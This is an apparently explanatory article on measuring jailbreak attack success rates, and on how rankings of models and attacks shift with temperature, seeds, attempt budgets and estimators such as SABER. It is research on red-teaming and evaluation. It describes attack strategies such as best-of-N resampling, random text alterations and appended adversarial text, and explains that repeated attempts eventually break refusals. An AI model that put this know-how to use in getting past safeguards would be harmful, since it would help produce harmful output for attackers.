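# How jailbreak robustness rankings depend on sampling settings and evaluation seeds

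## How a jailbreak success rate is produced

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. An attack is a method for producing such inputs. There are many attacks, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a curated collection of 258 papers on jailbreaks from 2022 to 2024. An attack is usually measured by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Researchers use ASR to rank both target models (the models under attack) by robustness and attacks by effectiveness.

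An attack success rate (ASR) is produced in several steps, and the tester chooses settings at nearly every one. A language model's output is partly random, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and give a harmful answer on the next. Many tests turn this randomness off to make results repeatable. An attacker has no reason to turn it off and can repeat the request, so it is unclear how well the published rankings describe the risk from repeated attempts.

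### One request, from prompt to answer

A test set might contain a request for a phishing email. The tester can send it to the model unchanged, which gives a baseline, or first apply an attack that rewords it or surrounds it with other text.

The target model receives the user's message after a system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions. A chat template wraps everything in special tokens and layout that mark who is speaking. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The system prompt and the template can each differ between two tests of the same model. *ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of eleven models run without a system prompt, found that ten of them carry their chat template inside the model file. The eleventh gets its template from the serving software, so a different version of that software could change the text the model receives. The study recommends recording the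 software version next to the model's name.

System prompts can also differ between the models being compared. *DuplexJail* (2026) tested four speech models, two of them with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The other two ran without it because one cannot accept a system prompt through its released interface and the instruction caused decoding failures in the other. A difference in attack success rate between the two pairs could come from the models or from the instruction.

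### How the model picks each token

The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities towards the favourite, and a high one flattens them. Take an invented case in which only three tokens can open the answer, and "Sorry" leads to a refusal:

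| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

The formula is undefined at zero, so software handles temperature 0 by always choosing the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

Two further settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (a threshold here, not the success probability below). In the row for temperature 1, a top-k of 2 removes "The", while a top-p of 0.8 leaves only "Sorry", which makes that step effectively greedy. You therefore can't tell how random a test was from its temperature alone. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports all three settings and the seed for two of its three target models: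 temperature 0.8, top-k 40, top-p 0.9 and seed 0.

The seed is the number that starts the random draws. A sampled run should give the same result when repeated with the same seed, settings, software and hardware, so a test can be repeatable without greedy decoding. Greedy decoding does remove the need to choose a seed. A sampled run with a single seed still records only one of the answers the model might have given.

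The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the text before it, so a single different word near the start can lead to a different answer. The probabilities across the whole answer determine the per-request success probability, p, which is the chance that one attempt at a given request yields a harmful answer. A greedy run cannot measure p because it follows one path and records only whether that path ends in harm. It opens with a refusal whether the model would do so in 51% of sampled attempts or 99.9%. It can also overstate the risk, because when the greedy path is harmful, the test records a success even if many sampled attempts would have ended in refusal.

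### From answers to one percentage

The judge then labels the answer. Some judges only search for stock refusal phrases, and others are language models given written criteria. Judges make mistakes, so some apparent successes are judging errors. Even with a perfect judge, evaluators would still have to choose how to combine its verdicts into a success rate.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because the figure usually counts requests, not attempts. If a tester collects many answers to the phishing request and one is harmful, the request typically counts as a success, and the chance of that rises with every extra attempt even if p stays the same. They describe a published comparison in which one method collected 392 answers per request, eight from each of 49 decoding configurations,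 and a scoring model picked the answer that went to the judge. The other attack got only one answer per request, but the published comparison reported both results as ASR.

The budget, or number of attempts allowed per request, also varies within single studies. Of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues ran, some obtained one answer per request and another obtained up to 25, of which only the last five were eligible for selection. They say that the budgets differ and that their main results do not compare the attacks on equal terms.

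When an attack has several variants, the tester must also choose how to combine their results. Suppose variant A works only on the first of two requests and variant B only on the second. The success rate is 100% if a request counts as broken when any variant works, but 50% if the tester reports the best single variant. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known papers use the label "Top-1" for both kinds of figure. They also found that many papers define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the released code, so readers often cannot tell which figure is reported.

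### Three questions a test may ask

With the attack and the target model fixed, a test can measure success in three ways. ASR@1 is the single-attempt success rate, calculated by averaging p, the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds, over all requests. ASR@N is the share of requests that yield at least one answer judged harmful within N attempts. A test can also measure how many requests the attack succeeds on every time, which matters to someone who needs it to be dependable. That depends on how many requests have a p at or very near 1.

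Two models with the same ASR@1 can differ widely on other measures. In a hypothetical test of ten requests, model A gives a harmful answer to each request 10% of the time, while model B always complies with one request and never with the other nine. Both have an ASR@1 of 10%. As the number of attempts per request grows, A's rate climbs towards 100% if one success is enough, but falls towards 0% if every attempt must succeed. B's rate stays at 10% in both cases. A greedy test would most likely score A at 0% and B at 10%, making A look safer, even though an attacker who keeps trying would get harmful answers to more requests from A.

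Published tests differ in which of these they address. *DuplexJail* reports the mean ASR over three decoding runs with its standard deviation. The mean estimates ASR@1, and the standard deviation roughly shows how much the average varies between runs. Neither figure shows whether the same requests succeeded each time, so ASR@3 can't be calculated from them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, focuses more on dependability. It ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably under identical conditions.

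### Ranking models and ranking attacks

A model ranking compares target models under the same attacks, while an attack ranking compares attacks on the same models. We can infer little about one ranking from evidence that the other is unstable. If a higher temperature raised every model's ASR by half, the model ranking would not change. Giving one attack a bigger budget could move it above other attacks without changing the order of the models.

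The best attack depends on the target. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks against ten models with one dataset and one judge. On GPT-5.1, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack, with a mean of 29.5%. Attacks that try independent variants averaged 50.9% on that model, against 26.8% for attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's answers. On GPT-4, the attacks that revise their prompts did better, averaging 71.5% against 45.0%. Any single robustness score for GPT-5.1 therefore depends heavily on which attacks are included in the average. The study kept each attack's published configuration and did not equalise budgets, so its results don't show which attack would succeed most often with a fixed number of attempts.

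### The conventions of HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from 2024 tried to standardise evaluation. For one of them, *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours and compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences under one procedure. The target model answers by greedy decoding, which they chose for efficiency and because earlier work used it. They fixed the answer length at 512 tokens because, under the older phrase-matching judges, length alone could change ASR by up to 30%. For most behaviours, the judge is a version of the open model Llama 2 13B that they trained for the task, and it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. They preferred an open judge because a company can change a closed one without warning. They also list the system prompt among the factors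 that may affect robustness.

HarmBench also departs from the habit of counting requests. An attack may produce several test cases $x_i$ for one behaviour $y$, and the ASR is the average over all M of them:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's greedy answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of the five test cases for each behaviour succeeds, HarmBench's figure is 20%, while a best-of-five count, which needs only one success per behaviour, gives 100% on the same answers.

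Mazeika and colleagues rank both models and attacks by average ASR, and an average depends on what goes into it. Their main results table covers all the text behaviours. In it GCG, an automated search that needs access to the model's internals, averages 54.3%, and TAP-Transfer, which reuses prompts developed on other models, averages 48.3%. But the GCG figure covers 19 models and the TAP-Transfer figure 29, including Claude models on which TAP-Transfer almost never worked. On the 19 models that faced both attacks the averages are 54.3% and 53.6%, and most of the gap is gone. (Their chart of the strongest attacks uses open models only, which avoids most of this problem.)

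Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) prioritised reproducibility in *JailbreakBench*. Their benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours and supplies the system prompts, chat templates and judge. Target models run at temperature 0 and generate 150 tokens by default. To choose the judge, they compared six candidates on 300 expert-labelled examples. Llama-3-70B agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%, and they chose Llama-3-70B because its weights are open. They also archive the attack prompts so that others can rerun them.

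JailbreakBench uses greedy decoding, which fixes the model's answer to a given prompt, but an attack can still try many prompts. Against Llama-2, GCG used about 256,000 queries per behaviour and reached a 3% attack success rate (ASR). Another attack reached 90% with an average of 25 queries, not counting those used to prepare its template and starting point. Chao and colleagues report average queries next to the ASR for most attacks, so readers can at least see the difference.

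Temperature 0 did not make the results perfectly repeatable. On a local machine, the only remaining randomness comes from the graphics processor's arithmetic, which Chao and colleagues call usually negligible. Tiny rounding differences can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. When they ran some models, Vicuna in particular, through a hosting company, the ASR differed from local runs by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. On 100 behaviours that is a net change of one to three requests, and more may have changed in opposite directions. A two-point lead on such a leaderboard could therefore be due to where the model ran. Hosted models can also change between tests. After the benchmark's attack prompts were released, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

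Both benchmarks' rankings are obsolete because the models they compared are long out of date, but parts of the benchmarks remain in daily use. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *JailbreakBench* in a database of benchmark results marks the test as saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the systems. The entry stores the primary and historical judge decisions as separate grading protocols. HarmBench's judge has lasted better. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) chose it as the dedicated classifier to examine, using 596 of HarmBench's human-labelled answers, and *DuplexJail* uses it to score transcripts.

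Recent work has not settled on one rule for decoding. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) stays close to the 2024 convention. It uses a neutral system prompt where the vendor allows one, and it sets the temperature to one millionth for hosted models because some commercial services offer no fully deterministic mode. *ASCII Attack* uses the default settings of its serving software and states that it did not measure sensitivity to others. *StrongREJECT* in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests created with the UK AI Security Institute, lets users set the temperature, attack, judge and number of repeats on the command line.

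## Why more attempts can reverse a ranking

A model that looks safer than another when each request gets one attempt can look more dangerous when each request gets fifty, even though neither model has changed. This reversal is a result of arithmetic and depends on how p, the probability that a single attempt at a given request succeeds, varies across requests.

### From one attempt to many

Take a single request, and suppose every attempt at it succeeds with the same probability p, however the earlier attempts went. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting it within N attempts is

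$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts, 64% after fifty and 87% after a hundred. While the number of attempts (N) is far below 1/p, this chance is about N times p, so each attempt adds about p. Later attempts add less because the attacker has probably already succeeded.

Researchers who test models on mathematics and programming call the same formula pass@k, where k is the number of attempts and success means a correct answer. Much of the statistics in this area comes from their work. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply the formula to both these tests and jailbreak tests, because rare correct proofs and rare harmful answers pose the same estimation problem.

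Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define one jailbreak attempt as a full pass in which the attack produces a prompt, the target model answers it, and the judge gives a verdict, with fresh randomness at each stage. Under this definition, p describes a particular combination of request, attack, target and judge, so changing any of them may change p.

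### Averaging over a test set

A test set contains K requests, each with its own p. Averaging the formula over them gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

For N = 1, ASR@N is the mean of the p values. For N = 2, it is 2m − m² − v, where m is their mean and v is their variance. So if two models have the same ASR@1, the one whose p values vary more has the lower ASR@2. Each further attempt adds a higher power of p, so ASR@N depends on finer details of the distribution. At large N, it depends mostly on the requests with p below roughly 1/N, because the attacker has almost certainly broken the others.

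ASR@1, the mean m of p across requests, sets a lower and an upper limit on ASR@N. ASR@N is lowest when p is either 0 or 1 on every request, because extra attempts then change nothing and it stays at m. It reaches its maximum, 1 − (1 − m)^N, when p is the same on every request. A published ASR@1 of 2% is therefore compatible with an ASR@100 anywhere from 2% to 87%.

### Models that trade places

Suppose two hypothetical models have different single-attempt rates. Model A gives a harmful answer to the same 10% of requests on every attempt and never to the rest. Model B has a probability p = 0.02 of giving a harmful answer on each attempt at any request.

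| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 63.6% |

A looks five times worse than B at one attempt, but B looks worse from the sixth attempt on. ASR@1 is accurate for someone who asks only once, and ASR@50 is accurate for someone who asks fifty times.

Real models are unlikely to be as tidy as A or B, so it helps to let p vary smoothly. The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, its mean is α/(α + β), and its density is proportional to

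$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so α alone decides how thickly the requests crowd towards p = 0. A small α means a big crowd there. The two distributions below both have a mean of 2%:

| Attempts per request | Beta(0.1, 4.9) | Beta(1, 49) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 11% | 17% |
| 100 | 27% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 95% |

Under Beta(0.1, 4.9), about 61% of requests have a per-attempt success probability p below one in a thousand, and a few vulnerable requests raise the mean to 2%. Under Beta(1, 49), the mean is also 2%, but only about 5% of requests have a p that low. Because the means are equal, a test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the two models, however many requests it includes.

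*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) has a smaller example, which compares two hypothetical sets of three problems. The chances of solving each problem in one attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. The first set starts ahead, with an average success rate of 53% against 13%. The second set overtakes it by the eleventh attempt, and at 100 attempts the rates are about 70% and 99.8%. By then, the first set's two easy problems are almost certain to have been solved, but its hard problem is still unlikely to have been.

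The same arithmetic applies when comparing two attacks on one model. A reversal is impossible if one model has the higher p on every request, because that model does worse at every budget. The ranking can reverse only if each model has the higher p on some requests.

The ranking also depends on the attacker's aim. ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying one particular request. Feng and colleagues also analyze an attacker who picks a new harmful request at random each time and is satisfied with any success. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − m)^N, which depends only on the mean m, so the ranking at one attempt holds for any number of attempts. Against this attacker, A is worse, with a 99.5% chance of at least one harmful answer in fifty tries, compared with 64% for B.

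This shows that reversals can happen, but not how often they do. To estimate their frequency, we need to know how p is distributed in real models, and measuring that takes many attempts per request.

### What greedy decoding hides

Because model B refuses 98% of the time, a greedy test would most likely score it at 0% and A at 10%, and repeating the test fifty times would give the same answers. Greedy decoding in effect replaces each p with a 0 or a 1, so a request with a small but nonzero p is scored as perfectly safe, and every model looks like model A, whose rate does not grow with the number of attempts.

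Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, saw both effects. When they sent 159 unaltered HarmBench requests 500 times each, the success rate at temperature 0 barely rose. They also took altered prompts that had already worked once and ran each 100 more times. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these prompts produced harmful answers 46% of the time at temperature 1 and 52% at temperature 0. The averages are close but the distributions are very different, because at temperature 0 the prompts split into two groups, one that succeeded consistently and one that failed consistently. Since the researchers chose prompts that had already worked, these percentages don't measure the risk of a typical request.

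Greedy decoding hides less when the attack rewords the request each time, because some of the new prompts may have a harmful greedy answer.

### Estimating ASR@N from recorded attempts

A tester has to estimate p from the number of successes, c, in n attempts at a request. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. The underestimate is worst for requests with no successes, because the formula then gives 0% at every budget. For example, if the true p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The tester would then predict that the request never breaks, although the true chance of breaking it within 1,000 attempts is 99.3%.

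A better estimator uses only the recorded attempts and assumes nothing about how p is distributed:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

The denominator counts the ways of choosing N attempts from the n recorded ones, and the numerator counts the choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for N = 10 is 19.1%, while the plug-in formula gives 18.3%. Averaging over requests gives an estimate of ASR@N without the downward bias. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits the estimator to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for testing code-writing models. It stresses that the n attempts must be independent draws for the same prompt. Some testers of code have instead used the number of test cases in one submission as n, and the result then doesn't measure success over repeated attempts.

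The estimator works only when n is at least N. A tester with 100 attempts per request can estimate ASR@100 or ASR@20 but not ASR@1000. Running 1,000 attempts on each of 159 requests means generating and judging 159,000 answers for one attack on one model. Testers who want to estimate ASR for more attempts than they can run have to extrapolate, which requires an assumption about the requests on which no attempt has succeeded yet.

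### SABER: predicting large budgets from small ones

Feng and colleagues call their method SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". It assumes that the values of p across a test set follow a Beta distribution. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. A request with no successes counts as evidence that its p is small, not as proof that it is zero. Kazdan and colleagues had proposed the same kind of fit a few months earlier.

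Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts has an exact form:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N this simplifies to

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-cN^{-\alpha},\qquad c=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}$$

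Each tenfold increase in the budget divides the unbroken share by 10^α, so the share falls to 10% of its previous value when α = 1 but only to 79% when α = 0.1. A small α therefore means that risk grows slowly, as the table of Beta distributions above shows. One sentence in the paper instead associates a small α with rapidly growing risk, which contradicts the paper's own formula and fitted values.

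The simple law is accurate only when N is large compared with β. At 100 attempts, it gives 26.7% for Beta(0.1, 4.9), close to the exact 27.0%, but 51% for Beta(1, 49), where the exact figure is 67%. Feng and colleagues say that common attacks often have α below 1 and β below 2, where the law is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 attempts on. However, only two of their twelve fits fall in that region. Their correction replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which brings the Beta(1, 49) figure to 67%.

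Their preferred version, the anchored estimator, avoids c altogether. It starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the fit only for the rate of growth:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

Suppose 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α̂, the fitted value of α, is 0.5. The estimator predicts that 12.6% will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 87%. The plug-in formula would still give about 60%, because it counts every request that survived the first 100 attempts as unbreakable.

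To test this, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two target models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, with 159 HarmBench requests and two judges. One attack makes random changes to the text, one uses a trained model to add text after the request, and one uses a trained model to rewrite the request. They sampled at temperature 1 and made 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew ASR@1000 for all twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. They gave the estimators only 100 attempts per request. On average, the anchored estimator's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points and the plug-in formula's by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the errors in the results table average 1.66.) The anchored estimator's largest error was about 6 points, and nine of its twelve predictions were too low, a tendency Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

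They also predicted how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations whose true values were 484, 320 and 223. "About 300 attempts to break 95% of requests" is easier to interpret than a single-attempt percentage, and it accounts for how the success rate grows with more attempts.

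This is good evidence for extrapolating by a factor of ten on the same requests, but weaker evidence for anything beyond that. The 100 attempts came from the same pool as the 10,000, so the test involved no change of requests, model version or judge. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in nine of the twelve combinations. It also implies that every request breaks eventually. If some requests cannot be broken, for example because a filter always blocks them, the curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for that case, but it may be hard to tell from the data when to use it, because even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a p of up to about 0.03%.

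The number of requests also limits precision. The average error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. In a simulation with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Kazdan and colleagues suggest making more attempts at the requests that have not yet succeeded, since it hardly matters whether an easy request has a p of 25% or 75% when the number of attempts is large.

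### An attack ranking that reverses

In the same experiment, on GPT-4.1-mini with HarmBench's own judge, the random text changes had a lower measured success rate than ADV-LLM (the attack that appends text) at one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. The fitted values in the table below explain this reversal. The ASR@1 column is the mean of the fitted Beta distribution, and the last column is measured.

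| Attack on GPT-4.1-mini | α | β | ASR@1 from the fit | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended text (ADV-LLM) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Rewritten requests (Jailbreak-R1) | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 99.97% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM drops from first place to last as attempts increase. As with model A, many requests break easily and many others hardly ever break. The other two attacks have a larger α and keep breaking more of the remaining requests. The second judge, GPT-4.1-mini with written criteria, gives lower success rates but the same two rankings.

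The reversal does not occur on Llama-3.1-8B. ADV-LLM has by far the highest fitted ASR@1, 68% with HarmBench's judge, and it still ranks first after 1,000 attempts, by which point it has broken every request. This may be because its developers trained it on a closely related Llama model. Any claim that one attack overtakes another therefore needs to specify the target model.

The figures also suggest that the two models' ranking reverses with more attempts. Under the random text changes, the fitted ASR@1 is 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama looks considerably safer. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts, and at 1,000 the measured rates are 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama. With the second judge, the gap nearly closes but the order stays the same. I would treat the reversal as tentative, because the single-attempt rates come from fits and the size of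 the final gap depends on the judge.

The comparisons are based on the number of attempts, without adjusting for the compute each attempt takes. Running a second language model for every prompt takes more compute than shuffling some letters. A provider's rate limits or account bans could also stop an attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

### Is the curve a power law?

Under the law 1 − cN^(−α), the unbroken share follows a power law, so multiplying the budget by ten always shrinks it by the same factor. Before SABER derived this law, Hughes and colleagues had observed a very similar pattern. For most models, −log(ASR) plotted against N falls on a roughly straight line when both axes are logarithmic. (When the success rate is near 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the unbroken share.) They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the final success rate at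 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 points. The predictions were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high.

The straight line is surprising because the failure probability for a single request, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, by the same factor with every added attempt, which is far faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how exponential curves can average to a power law. As N grows, the easy requests are broken first and the remaining ones are harder, so the average falls more slowly. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). A Beta distribution has that shape, with b = α. They also explained why Llama 3 8B's curve in the data from Hughes and colleagues fell faster than any power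 law. The attack broke every request to that model within the budget, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the decline.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks follow a different law altogether. With no attack or a weak one, they too find a power law. With a strong attack on a weaker model, they find an extra exponential factor:

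$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The constant μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack raises even the safest request to, for example, p = 1%, the extra factor is 0.99^N, which is 37% at 100 attempts and about 0.004% at 1,000. A forecast that assumes a pure power law would then badly underestimate the risk at large budgets. In their experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent away from the straight line under attack, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it.

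*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) challenges SABER most directly, disputing both the fixed exponent and the exponential turn. Biroli tested two open Qwen2.5 models on 400 harmful requests, using up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the local exponent (the slope of the curve at a given budget) rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, whereas a power law would have kept it constant. Biroli's own model assumes that the logarithm of p follows roughly a bell curve across requests. Fewer requests then have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly.

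Biroli then fitted both models to the first 100 attempts and compared their forecasts up to 10,000 attempts. The bell-curve model's forecasts of the share of requests still unbroken were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both targets. Forecasts from SABER's Beta distribution were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller target and 1.9 on the larger. The difference matters little in practice for the smaller target, because the two forecasts separate only after about 300 attempts, when less than one request in a thousand is unbroken. For the larger target, they separate within a few hundred attempts.

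Biroli attributes the exponential turn to the finite size of the test set. Any finite test set has a hardest request. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that one request, and a single request's curve is always exponential. When Biroli redrew the curve for random subsets of the requests, the turn came later in larger subsets, as expected if it came from running out of requests. Judging errors are a further complication, because a human check found that almost all the apparent successes on the hardest requests were false alarms.

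I find Biroli convincing on the drifting exponent, which shows up at budgets where no single request dominates the curve. The case against an exponential law is less complete, because Biroli tested only random alterations and says the model does not cover attacks that refine their prompts step by step. One of the strong attacks Halder and colleagues used was of that kind. Such an attack might leave no request with a p near zero, in which case a larger test set would not remove the turn.

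Fitting a straight line has problems whichever law is right. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. A curve can also look straight at small budgets and bend later, when a slower component takes over. A forecast at ten times the measured budget can support ranking one model above another when the gap between them is wide, but not when it is only two or three points.

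Despite this disagreement, Biroli's model also predicts that a wide spread of difficulty makes a language model less safe over few attempts and safer over many, so rankings can reverse just as they can with the Beta distribution.

### When attempts are not independent

The analysis so far assumes that attempts at a request are independent and have the same success probability p. Greedy decoding with a fixed prompt violates this assumption completely, since the second attempt repeats the first. Generating one altered prompt and sampling many answers to it violates the assumption less severely.

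Suppose half of the possible alterations of a request have a 4% chance of success and the other half have none, so the average p is 2%. Fifty attempts with a new alteration each time succeed with probability 64%, as before. Fifty answers to a single alteration succeed with probability 43%, because half the time that alteration never works. Biroli proves that repeated answers to one prompt never have a higher chance of success than the same number of fresh alterations. Two studies can therefore report different ASR@50 results for the same attack and model if one of them reused its prompts.

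A common shortcut is to convert N related attempts into a smaller number of independent ones. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same adjustment from survey statistics, where people from one household count for less than the same number of strangers. In the example above ρ is about 0.02, and fifty attempts shrink to 25. Putting 25 into the original formula gives 40%, fairly near the true 43%. With ρ = 0.1, no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones. *UpSkill* itself calls the formula crude. Survey statisticians designed it for averages, and the chance of at least one success is a different quantity.

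Dependence between attempts is also hard to detect from the success curve alone. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) fits the same flattening curve either by letting problems differ in difficulty or by letting attempts be correlated. A tester who sees ASR@N level off would therefore need to look at how the attempts were made to tell whether the remaining requests are hard or the attempts are too alike.

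Dependence can also help the attacker. Many attacks revise their prompts after each refusal, so a later attempt may have a better chance than an earlier one. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method for this reason. The exact formula for them is

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_j)$$

where p_j is the chance that attempt j succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. Suppose p_j starts at 1% and rises by one point with each attempt. Ten attempts then succeed with probability 43%, while a forecast from the first attempt alone would be 10%. SABER can't be expected to predict the result of such an attack from its early attempts, because those attempts do not have the success rate of the later ones.

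## Experiments that vary temperature and seed one answer at a time

Experimenters can see directly how p, the per-request success probability, varies in real models by sending the same request to the same model several times, changing only the temperature or the seed, and judging each answer separately.

### Twenty answers to each request

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench, an older collection, and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 20 answers per request per model and 70,080 in all. Top-k and top-p were off, and there was no system prompt. For comparisons between models, Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

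These results cover only plain requests, with no attack applied. An attack might push many requests towards an intermediate p, where verdicts change often, or towards a p near 1, where they rarely change. We can't tell which from Larsen's data.

The verdict changed across the 20 answers for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Part of that variation comes from pooling four temperatures. The table below gives the share of requests whose verdict changed among five answers generated at the same temperature with different seeds.

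| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Llama is the second most stable model at temperature 0 and the least stable at temperature 1, while Qwen 3 moves up the ranking. Llama's 0.8-point gap to Qwen 2.5 at temperature 1 is too small to be meaningful with 876 requests. The change in order between Llama and Qwen 3 is better supported, since the gaps between them are about 7 points in one direction and 5 in the other.

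This ranking measures only stability, and a more stable model can still be less safe. Gemma was the most stable of the four but refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, compared with 92.5% for Qwen 3. Gemma fully complied in about 7% of answers and Qwen 3 in about 1%.

Temperature 1 also produced the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, against an average of about 6% over all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that answers at high temperature may be less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. Greedy decoding therefore did not understate the single-attempt rate in this experiment. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise found that the single-attempt rate was nearly flat across the 49 decoding configurations mentioned earlier. If greedy tests understate risk, the effect should appear over repeated attempts.

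Larsen's figures give a rough breakdown of how consistently models comply. Of 3,504 pairings of a model with a request, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers, and the other 87% never did. In 11.4% of pairings, some answers complied fully and others did not, so the models complied every time in fewer than 2%. Asking once succeeds about 6% of the time on average, and asking 20 times succeeds at least once for 13% of pairings, roughly double.

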